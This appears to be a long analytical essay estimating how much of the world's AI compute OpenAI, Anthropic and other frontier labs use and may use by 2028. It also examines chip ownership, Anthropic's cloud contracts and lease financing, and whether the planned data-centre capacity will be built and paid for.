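The two percentages in the second step are largely guesses. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's overall share at between about a third and two-thirds of Google's running chips. One piece of evidence is an item in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, that mainly covers shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development costs. Using its own chips also costs Google less than renting Nvidia chips would, so a similar budget could buy more compute. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to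 reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to the cloud business, because the two together would leave only a tenth for the consumer version of Gemini, the advertising systems and everything else.

Meta's frontier lab also gets only part of its company's computing power. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running, but many of its chips run its recommendation systems. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but later that year it hired heavily for its frontier lab and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Analysts on a podcast estimated that recommendations used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips in mid-2025. Epoch AI, in a range it calls "vibe-sy", estimates that the frontier lab gets between a third and four-fifths of Meta's computing power.

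SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because almost all its compute was in two sites that SpaceX, now a listed company, has described in public filings. The two sites held 554,000 H100e, and rented chips add perhaps 60,000. A later run of the model, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next expansion was already working, raises the estimate from 615,000 to 635,000.

### The combined share

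The next table shows the sum of the medians as a share of the chips running at the end of 2025 (12 million H100e if installation takes two quarters, 16 million if it takes one) and as a share of the 20 million sold.

| Labs | Compute in use (million H100e) | Share of 12 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.93 | 24% | 18% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 4.52 | 38% | 28% | 23% |
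| All five labs | 6.13 | 51% | 38% | 31% |

Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI and Anthropic's share was 15 to 20%, before it finished its detailed estimates. The later median estimates fit that range unless installation takes two quarters. Based on the reference total of 16 million, even the five labs together were using well under half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

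The 18% estimate for the two labs' combined share of 16 million has a 90% interval of roughly 14 to 22% if the errors in the estimates for each lab are independent. The interval is probably somewhat wider, because both labs' estimates rely on power figures from OpenAI. If OpenAI was quoting facility power for itself, it may have done the same for Anthropic, and both estimates would then be too high.

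Epoch AI counts the cloud-hosted chips that run Claude, but not the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Adding Microsoft's chips could raise the two labs' share from 18% to 21%, and removing the cloud-hosted chips that run Claude would lower it by less than one percentage point.

Epoch AI estimates the size of Anthropic's cloud-hosted business from what Anthropic paid its cloud partners. The partners reportedly take about half of the gross profit on these sales, which would be 20 to 40% of the revenue. They received $360 million in 2025, so the sales came to something like $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of what Anthropic earned from running its models. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training, so Epoch AI estimates that the chips behind these sales made up only a tenth of the total. In May, Epoch AI had treated these chips as an extra 25% on top of Anthropic's compute.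 The cloud-hosted part may have grown since. Early in 2026, when Anthropic reported annual revenue of $30 billion, OpenAI claimed that the figure would be $8 billion lower under OpenAI's accounting rules.

### Carrying the share forward

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed base tripled in 2025. A lab that grows fourfold while the world grows threefold multiplies its share by 4/3 each year. In general:

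share after *n* years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^*n*

If the labs' share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, it will be about 2.37 times as large after three years. A share of 15% at the end of 2025 would grow to 20% by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 36% by the end of 2028. A share of 20% would grow to 27%, 36% and 47% on the same dates, and the measured share of 18% would reach 43% by the end of 2028.

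Epoch AI calls its own version of this calculation a "naïve illustration". In it, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch warns that two years of data are too few to establish a trend, but it still expects the two labs' share to rise because their revenue and funding let them buy compute faster than the industry adds it.

The result depends heavily on both growth rates, because an error in either compounds for three years. The next table starts from 18% and shows the two labs' share at the end of 2028.

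| Labs' yearly growth | World grows 2.2 times a year | World grows 2.6 times | World grows 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 times | 46% | 28% | 18% |
| 3.5 times | 73% | 44% | 29% |
| 4 times | over 100% | 66% | 43% |

Recent evidence suggests that the world's compute is growing less than threefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to late 2026. If the labs quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the world's grew 2.6 times, their share would reach 28% by the end of the year, the same figure derived from Patel's inputs.

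Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives an even lower growth rate of about 2.2 times a year, falling to 1.25 times by 2031. It predicts that a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips will slow the build-out. But these rates are for growth in gigawatts. If computing power per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, growth of 2.2 times in gigawatts becomes 2.9 times in H100e.

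The growth rate for the labs may also be wrong, because the fourfold figure describes OpenAI alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100e and Anthropic 209,000 at the end of 2024, which would mean that their combined computing power grew almost fivefold in 2025. If OpenAI's cloud bill gives the better estimate of its computing power in both years, the combined total grew about fourfold.

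The 2028 share rises or falls in proportion to the starting share. Including the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models raises the 2028 figure from 43% to 50%, assuming that they grow as fast as the rest. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, 50% more than the 20 GW estimated from chip counts. The two labs' 3.3 GW would then be 11% of the total, and their share would grow to 26% by the end of 2028. But the labs' share of gigawatts understates their share of computing power, because many of the other data centres run less efficient chips. China, for example, has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e.

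### Why the labs cannot outgrow the world for long

The table's impossible share of over 100% shows the limit of the formula. A lab can grow faster than the world only by taking a larger share of each year's new chips than its share of existing ones. If the world's compute triples in a year while the labs' compute quadruples, the world adds two units for every one it had and the labs add three. The labs' share of the new chips must therefore be one and a half times the share they held at the start of the year.

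| Year | Labs' share at the start | Share of new chips they must take | Labs' share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 18% | 27% | 24% |
| 2027 | 24% | 37% | 33% |
| 2028 | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| 2029 | 43% | 65% | 58% |
| 2030 | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| 2031 | 77% | 116% | – |

By 2031 the labs would need more chips than the world will add. They would run short earlier, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies want many of the new chips for themselves. Once they run short, the labs' computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

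The table's figures are close to Patel's forecast. He expects the two labs to take 30% of new capacity in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027, compared with 27% and 37% in the table. For 2028, the table gives the labs about half of new chips, while Patel's trend implies about 60%. Epoch AI's data don't rule out the higher figure, but reaching it would require the labs' computing power to outgrow the world's by a wider margin than in the illustration.

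Epoch AI argues that once the labs have absorbed the spare capacity, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry's compute quadruples too. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on AI chips and data centres would have to roughly triple every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the labs' growth will slow, although their compute can still increase for years even if spending stays flat.

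This also means the two growth rates are linked. If a shortage of chip-making equipment slows the world's growth to 2.2 times a year, OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to quadruple, because they are competing for the same chips. The results that combine fast lab growth with slow world growth are therefore the least likely in the earlier table.

### What the labs have spent since

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, so if both rates continue, their combined spending will grow about 3.3-fold a year at first.

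Spending and compute do not grow at the same rate. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill rose 2.7-fold while its compute rose more than fivefold, partly because newer chips do more work per dollar and partly because the full-year bill includes months when the fleet was smaller. But in 2026 the hourly rent of a GPU had risen by about 30% by May, and Anthropic was paying SpaceX far more than the normal rate. A fourfold increase in Anthropic's bill in 2026 may therefore have bought less than a fourfold increase in compute.

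Spending is also unlikely to keep growing this fast through 2028. If Anthropic's bill quadrupled every year, it would rise from $6.8 billion in 2025 to $435 billion in 2028, more than twice the revenue the company projects for that year. Even if it tripled every year, it would reach $184 billion, nearly all of the projected revenue. The projection may be too cautious, and investors can cover a shortfall for a while, but the 43% figure depends on the labs growing fourfold in all three years.

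### The AI 2027 forecast

An older forecast can be compared with what has happened since. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), estimated how much AI compute the world would have and who would use it. The summary states that the largest two or three companies "will have a 15-20% share" by the end of 2027, which could mean each company's share or their combined share.

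The detailed figures show that the 15 to 20% is the share for each lab. Dean estimates that at the end of 2027 OpenAI will have 20%, Google 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%. Together the five would have 65%, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have 31%. A reader who took 15 to 20% as the combined share would conclude that the labs had reached it two years early.

Dean also estimated each lab's share at the end of 2024, which implies a figure for a year later if the share grew at a steady rate. The last column below compares this figure with Epoch AI's medians, expressed as a share of the 20 million H100e sold because Dean's world total also comes from chip production.

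| Lab | End of 2024 (Dean) | End of 2027 (Dean) | End of 2025, at a steady rate | End of 2025 (from Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Google, frontier AI only | 6% | 16% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Meta, frontier AI only | 4% | 6% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 2% | 12% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Every lab was within a percentage point of its path, though some of that accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's 20 million. But he started from 8.5 million a year earlier, whereas a threefold increase to 20 million implies a start of about 6.7 million, so he overestimated the starting point and underestimated the growth. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found compute growth "mostly on pace", although progress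 on the scenario's quantitative measures as a whole was at roughly 65% of the predicted speed.

Dean's figures for 2027 look less reliable for some labs than for others. He assumed that Google would use 90% of its AI compute to develop advanced AI, but Google planned to give just over half to its cloud business in 2026. He also assumed that xAI would keep all its chips, but SpaceX now rents many of them to Anthropic and Google. These changes leave more compute for Anthropic, so its share could well exceed 11%. Dean's combined share for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2027 is 31%, very close to the 33% implied by Epoch AI's growth rates. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both mostly extend the same few years of rapid growth.

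### Forecasts for 2028

The labs' known plans, which fall well short of Patel's forecast, also imply a smaller share than the growth rates do. If computing power per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, the 15 GW that Measured AI projects for Anthropic would supply about 31 million H100e. Anthropic's compute would then grow about threefold a year instead of fourfold. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. If OpenAI grew at a steady rate from 12 GW to its 2030 target of 30 GW, it would have about 16 GW, or 36 million H100e, at the end of 2028.

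Together the labs would then have 67 million H100e. If the world's total of 16 million H100e grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, it will reach about 280 million, and the labs' share will be 24%. If OpenAI reaches 30 GW two years early, the labs' share will be 35%. The plans are probably too low, so these shares probably are too.

Even the largest sites provide only a small part of such totals. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1.9 GW in March 2028, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2.3 GW in May 2028 for OpenAI and Microsoft to share. The labs would need the equivalent of about 15 sites of this size to have 31 GW between them.

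Younger labs are unlikely to take much of the rest. FutureSearch's median forecasts for 2028 are 0.21 GW for Discovery Loop, which several leading Google researchers founded in August 2026, and 0.12 GW for Reflection AI. Thinking Machines Lab has an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least 1 GW from early 2027, but FutureSearch doubts that the lab can easily raise the money.

In Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), 85 forecasters put the largest share of compute held by any one organisation on 1 January 2028 at 25.4%. If "held" means owned, we can infer little from this forecast about OpenAI or Anthropic. Google already owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the forecast would come true if Google kept its share.

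## The view that the owners of the chips keep control

Patel and Epoch AI both count the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Measured by ownership instead, AI compute is already concentrated among the hyperscalers, and the two labs rent from them. The labs could use half of the world's compute at the end of 2028 while the hyperscalers still owned most of it. The dispute is over who decides how to use a chip when its owner and the lab renting it disagree.

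Some of those who favour the owners are talking about profit rather than control. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), the venture investor Veni Dhir says that the "biggest guaranteed winners are the infrastructure layer". She may be right about returns, but a chip owner can collect safe rent for years and have little say over how a lab uses the chips.

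### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then. Google alone had about 5 million, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The five companies' share is unlikely to rise much unless they buy a larger part of each year's chips. If the world had between 2 and 4 million H100e in early 2024, the five have bought 72 or 73% of everything sold since, which is hardly more than the share they now hold. Nvidia said that other customers led the growth in its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, which is a slight sign that the five companies' share could fall.

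Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI infers who owns them. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. For Nvidia's chips, it then relies on Nvidia's statements about its large cloud customers, a group that excludes Meta. Nvidia said these customers provided 45 to 50% of its data-centre revenue in most quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

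The research firm Omdia estimated that the five hyperscalers bought about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in 2024, and that Microsoft bought 485,000 of them, or 40%. If the five provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue, Microsoft provided about 18%. Bloomberg's analysts estimated Microsoft's share of that revenue at 19%.

Epoch AI compares the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have implied that Nvidia's chips were a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It had little analyst coverage of Oracle, but Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's and went mostly on computing equipment, which suggested a share of 7 to 8%.

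The combined 71% is more reliable than the split between companies, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total, while the split depends on analysts' work from 2024 and early 2025. Google's quarter of the world total consists mainly of its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI credits Google with every TPU, almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval would put Google's share at about 22 to 27%. Crediting every TPU to Google made sense for 2025, but it makes less sense now that Broadcom supplies TPUs for Anthropic's use through companies that Google does not own. Epoch AI plans to revisit the rule.

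### What Anthropic's contracts guarantee

Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026 and amended in November, shows what a tenant gets for its money. The table lists the terms that Tom's Hardware found in the October version, except for the Google minimum. That figure is the higher one from the 2 November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.

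| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | If Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
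| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year TPU leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 (SpaceX has the same right) |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or commits such a breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | If Lambda misses delivery milestones or commits such a breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to lease its building in time |

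The Google and Amazon minimums include a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe the remaining $20 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that the Amazon contract is non-cancellable unless Amazon commits a material breach. If that restriction binds both sides, Amazon cannot take back promised capacity for its own models as long as Anthropic keeps paying.

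Anthropic also decides what to run on most of this capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across its suppliers' data centres. That makes it easier to move work between suppliers. But the true-up makes moving expensive, because Anthropic would pay for both the capacity it left and the capacity it moved to. Threatening to leave Amazon or Google therefore gives Anthropic little bargaining power before the 2030s.

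The minimums also cover less computing than their size suggests. By Sean's arithmetic, they total about $34 billion a year for the three large clouds if spread evenly over the contracts. At $13 million per megawatt, that pays for about 2.6 GW, about a sixth of the 15 GW that Measured AI expects Anthropic to have in 2028. Payments will rise as suppliers deliver capacity, so they should be above the average in 2028. But most of Anthropic's growth would still have to come from purchases above the minimums or from other suppliers.

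SpaceX has kept much more freedom than the large cloud companies. It says in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it can use its computing power for its own products, such as Grok 5, while renting "select compute capacity" to others. Elon Musk wrote in the spring that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts said the deal would end in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, Infobae reports.

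If either side gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027. At $25 to 50 million per megawatt, Anthropic's payments of $37 billion a year would cover 0.7 to 1.5 GW. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* puts Anthropic's total for 2026 at more than 3.5 GW, so SpaceX may supply between a fifth and two-fifths of it, or somewhat less if Measured AI's estimate of 5 GW is right. A forecast for the end of 2028 that includes these chips assumes that neither side will end the agreements for at least 18 months after June 2027.

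Much less is public about OpenAI's rights as a tenant. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that its share sale will not happen this year. Investors therefore cannot yet read OpenAI's own account of which payments are minimums, when each supplier may leave, or who would take over the chips if OpenAI stopped paying. Suppliers' filings may fill some of the gap, but they can omit deals. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that CoreWeave had announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release but mentioned it in none of its filings with the securities regulator. Anthropic's terms may also be a poor guide to OpenAI's, since the two companies negotiated at different times and with different suppliers.

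### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors by leasing chips and buildings separately under Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent on the five-year leases at $125.2 billion, $36 billion below the Broadcom total in the table. The gap is about the size of Anthropic's first large TPU lease, so the lower figure may leave that lease out.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes that first lease. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this one transaction. The company uses the money to buy more than 1 GW of TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the loans with the rent. AI XPV Platform owns the racks, but it has no models to train and no cloud customers to serve, so it has no reason to take them back while Anthropic pays the rent on time.

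Other companies own the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for Anthropic. They lease the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a data-centre company, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years and can be extended twice, for five years each.

A building outlasts the chips inside it, so it matters who controls each. When a five-year chip lease ends, a lab that still holds the building can install newer chips, possibly from another designer. Under an ordinary cloud contract, the cloud company usually controls the building and chooses the chips. Power connections are scarce, so a long lease on a powered site may eventually be worth more than ownership of ageing chips.

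These leases make the ownership figures a weaker guide to control. If later racks cost as much as the first ones, the $161.2 billion of Broadcom rent would pay for nearly 5 GW. That is more than the three large clouds' minimums would cover, although part of the Google contract may pay for housing some of the same chips. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use similar structures for more than 20 GW of equipment for OpenAI and Anthropic by 2028. If they succeed, the hyperscalers' share of ownership may fall, with much of the difference going to shell companies.

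### Landlords as investors, distributors and rivals

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, though Mint puts the investment at $13 billion. The stake gives Amazon very little formal power. Amazon cannot hold more than 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer. Google's shares also carry no votes, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, while a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters.

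The investors have more influence through the conditions attached to their money. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion of further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google and AMD also tie part of their funding to leases or the installation of their equipment, and Anthropic may pay some of its rent to Broadcom in notes that can convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. A lab that needs such money has a reason to choose the investor's chips. Anthropic said selling shares to the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment, and in November it raised about $81.3 billion, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. This influence has therefore probably weakened.

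Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's products through their cloud platforms, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies bill the customers, keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices. That knowledge could affect how they allocate compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warns that they may "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn in their own competitive plans.

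Yet because of the same ties, they would lose money by harming Anthropic. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic's computing power would lose rent and sales fees, and its shares in Anthropic would be worth less. Microsoft has spread its interests more widely than the others. According to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, it held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion in November 2025, when it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Microsoft can profit whichever of the two labs does better, so it has less reason to favour one of them than a company with a single lab of its own has to favour that lab.

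Chip owners choose between renting out their chips and running their own models on them based largely on what those models can earn, and a leading lab's models can earn several times the normal rent. Google has to weigh both options because it has a competitive lab and a large cloud business. SpaceX built Colossus 1 to train Grok, then rented it out while Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT or Claude. If Grok 5 sells well, SpaceX will have a much stronger reason to use its chips itself. Meta faces the same choice as its frontier lab grows.

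### Who gets the chips in a shortage

Patel's forecast depends heavily on whether the owners of new chips rent them to the labs. Suppose the five hyperscalers keep buying 72% of the world's new AI compute, and every chip they don't buy goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two labs would then have 28% of the additions. To reach the 60% that Patel's trend implies for 2028, they would need another 32 percentage points from the hyperscalers, or 44% of the hyperscalers' purchases. Under Epoch AI's growth rates, the labs would need 49% of the additions, which would still mean renting 29% of the hyperscalers' purchases. In both cases they would actually need to rent more, because Chinese companies, SpaceX and many smaller buyers will keep some of the remaining chips.

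The hyperscalers can refuse to supply this much without breaking a contract, because they can keep new chips that they have not yet promised to anyone. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports of a leaked version of the prospectus, says that the large clouds increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and that it is struggling to get enough capacity from them. This evidence is second-hand, and a general shortage would cause the same difficulty even if no cloud company favoured its own models.

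Other evidence suggests that owners honor their contracts. Google is paying SpaceX an exceptionally high price to rent Nvidia chips while continuing to supply Anthropic with TPUs. If Google could freely take back the TPUs it supplies to Anthropic, it would have little reason to rent from SpaceX, although it may need Nvidia chips for cloud customers whose software does not run on TPUs. Microsoft likewise keeps renting existing capacity to OpenAI for much less than it could earn by using that capacity to sell models itself. Microsoft's incentive to keep capacity for itself applies mainly to capacity it has not yet rented out.

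Late deliveries would be a better test of whether the owner keeps control. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, Sean reports. If Microsoft's own AI products keep growing while Anthropic's deliveries slip, the owner is deciding who waits. If Microsoft limits its own products to deliver to Anthropic on time, the contract is limiting the owner's control. Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered and avoid paying for it, but it would still have to find the chips elsewhere during a shortage.

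Having many suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. Forkast describes Anthropic's contracts as designed so that no single supply failure can stop its models from running. This should work if one supplier withdraws, since Anthropic can shift its most important work to another. It helps much less if every owner wants its chips back at the same time, which is likely if AI models keep earning several times what their compute costs.

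### What happens if a lab stops paying

Anthropic has committed to years of fixed payments, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that this mismatch could badly strain the company's finances if business conditions change. A default is not close, because by Sean's calculation Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice what it owed over the following year.

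If Anthropic stopped paying, the outcome would depend on the kind of contract. Amazon already owns the chips it rents out, so it could give them to other customers or use them itself. Under the first TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold, and it would cover part of the lenders' losses. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack could well default on the building's lease if Anthropic stopped paying it, and Google would then have the right to pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

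Broadcom's guarantee on a further $63 billion of equipment, announced in October, covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $9 billion, bringing their total to $29 billion, and they would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom therefore has a strong interest in finding a tenant or buyer who will pay well.

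There may be few candidates to lease the chips after a default. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes that TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Google would be an obvious candidate, since it designed the chips and trains its own models on them. Anthropic Direct limits Google's involvement while Anthropic pays its rent, but after a default Google could end up with the racks and some of the buildings, even though it is a rival that Anthropic was trying to depend on less.

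## Whether the planned capacity will be built and paid for by 2028

A contract entitles a lab to computing power, but someone still has to build the data centre, find electricity for it, fill it with chips and pay for it all. All the estimates for the end of 2028 assume this will happen roughly on schedule. Builders have started work on most of the capacity due in 2027. Much of the capacity the labs expect in 2028 is at an earlier stage, and paying for it depends on revenue that neither lab has earned yet.

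### What OpenAI plans to build

OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and 30 GW by 2030. It announced the 2030 target in an April 2026 post, quoted in UDN's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026), and said it had identified more than 8 GW of the 10 GW it had promised in January 2025. It has since contracted for 10 GW in the United States, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But OpenAI was using only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and most of the 6 GW it has ordered from Oracle is still in development, according to 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*.

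OpenAI also changes its plans. It turned down an expansion of its site at Abilene, Texas, abandoned a project in Norway and paused one in Britain, where it blamed energy costs and regulation.

In February OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the forecast had risen to $750 billion by July. A presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion, but Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure may cover infrastructure that the February one left out.

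The $856 billion fits OpenAI's own target well. If OpenAI's capacity rises to 5 GW at the end of 2026, 12 GW in 2027, 16 GW in 2028, 22 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it would use about 71 gigawatt-years over the five years, taking the average of capacity at the start and end of each year. The $856 billion would then come to $12 million per megawatt a year, which is a normal rent. For Patel's trend to hold, OpenAI would need about 62 GW at the end of 2028. At the same rent, this would cost over $2.2 trillion by 2030, even if OpenAI added nothing after 2028.

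### What Anthropic has ordered

Anthropic has published no target for 2028, but the sizes of several contracts are known. The largest is with Amazon, for up to 5 GW over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Anthropic (2026) says only that its April agreement with Google and Broadcom is for "multiple gigawatts", mostly in the United States. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts it at about 3.5 GW. An earlier Google deal was for more than 1 GW, according to Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*.

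| Supplier | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 deal | Over 1 GW of TPUs | Online in 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom, 2026 deal | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | 2027 to 2031 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, mostly Trainium | Payments from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | 0.7 to 1.5 GW, judging by the price | From May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Payments from November 2026 |
| Fluidstack, five sites | 1.43 GW of buildings | In stages |
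| TeraWulf, Kentucky | 0.4 GW of buildings | 2027 and 2028 |

The last two rows should not be added to the rest, because the buildings may house chips from the Google and Broadcom deals. The four rows above Microsoft come to 10 or 11 GW. At $13 million per megawatt, the payments agreed with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda would buy roughly another 1.5 GW, for a total of about 12 GW, some of which will arrive after 2028. Anthropic would need further contracts or faster deliveries to reach the 15 GW that Measured AI projects for the end of 2028.

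### Why the dollar totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. They come from different dates and count different things.

The lowest total comes from Reuters, which saw a confidential version of the prospectus in September and reported planned spending of at least $518 billion. That total combines deals with Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX ($84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). All but the SpaceX and AMD deals are largely non-cancellable, which is why Reuters counted about 80% of the total as firm.

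The $567 billion figure is the top of a range. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports $417 billion of agreements plus $125 to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. MarketWatch calculated the $807 billion figure itself by combining firm commitments with spending that Anthropic may never owe. IBTimes UK cautions against treating that total as fixed liabilities.

The $900.9 billion comes from a November amendment to the public prospectus and covers purchases and leases up to 2045. By November, Anthropic had also signed larger deals, and the SpaceX agreements alone had grown from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

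Half of the money is therefore for the years after 2030 and adds nothing to capacity in 2028. Contract length also distorts the comparison, because a longer lease raises the total without adding chips. A building that costs $1 billion a year adds $20 billion to the total under a twenty-year lease, such as the one Cape Fear Advisors found for the Kentucky site, but only $5 billion under a five-year lease.

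The amounts due by 2030 are more useful. After the first year, $380.9 billion is due over the next 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. At $10 to $15 million per megawatt, that money pays for 8 to 12 GW, or less if the total includes SpaceX's expensive capacity. This estimate is close to the 12 GW from the list of contracts, and both are below Measured AI's projection.

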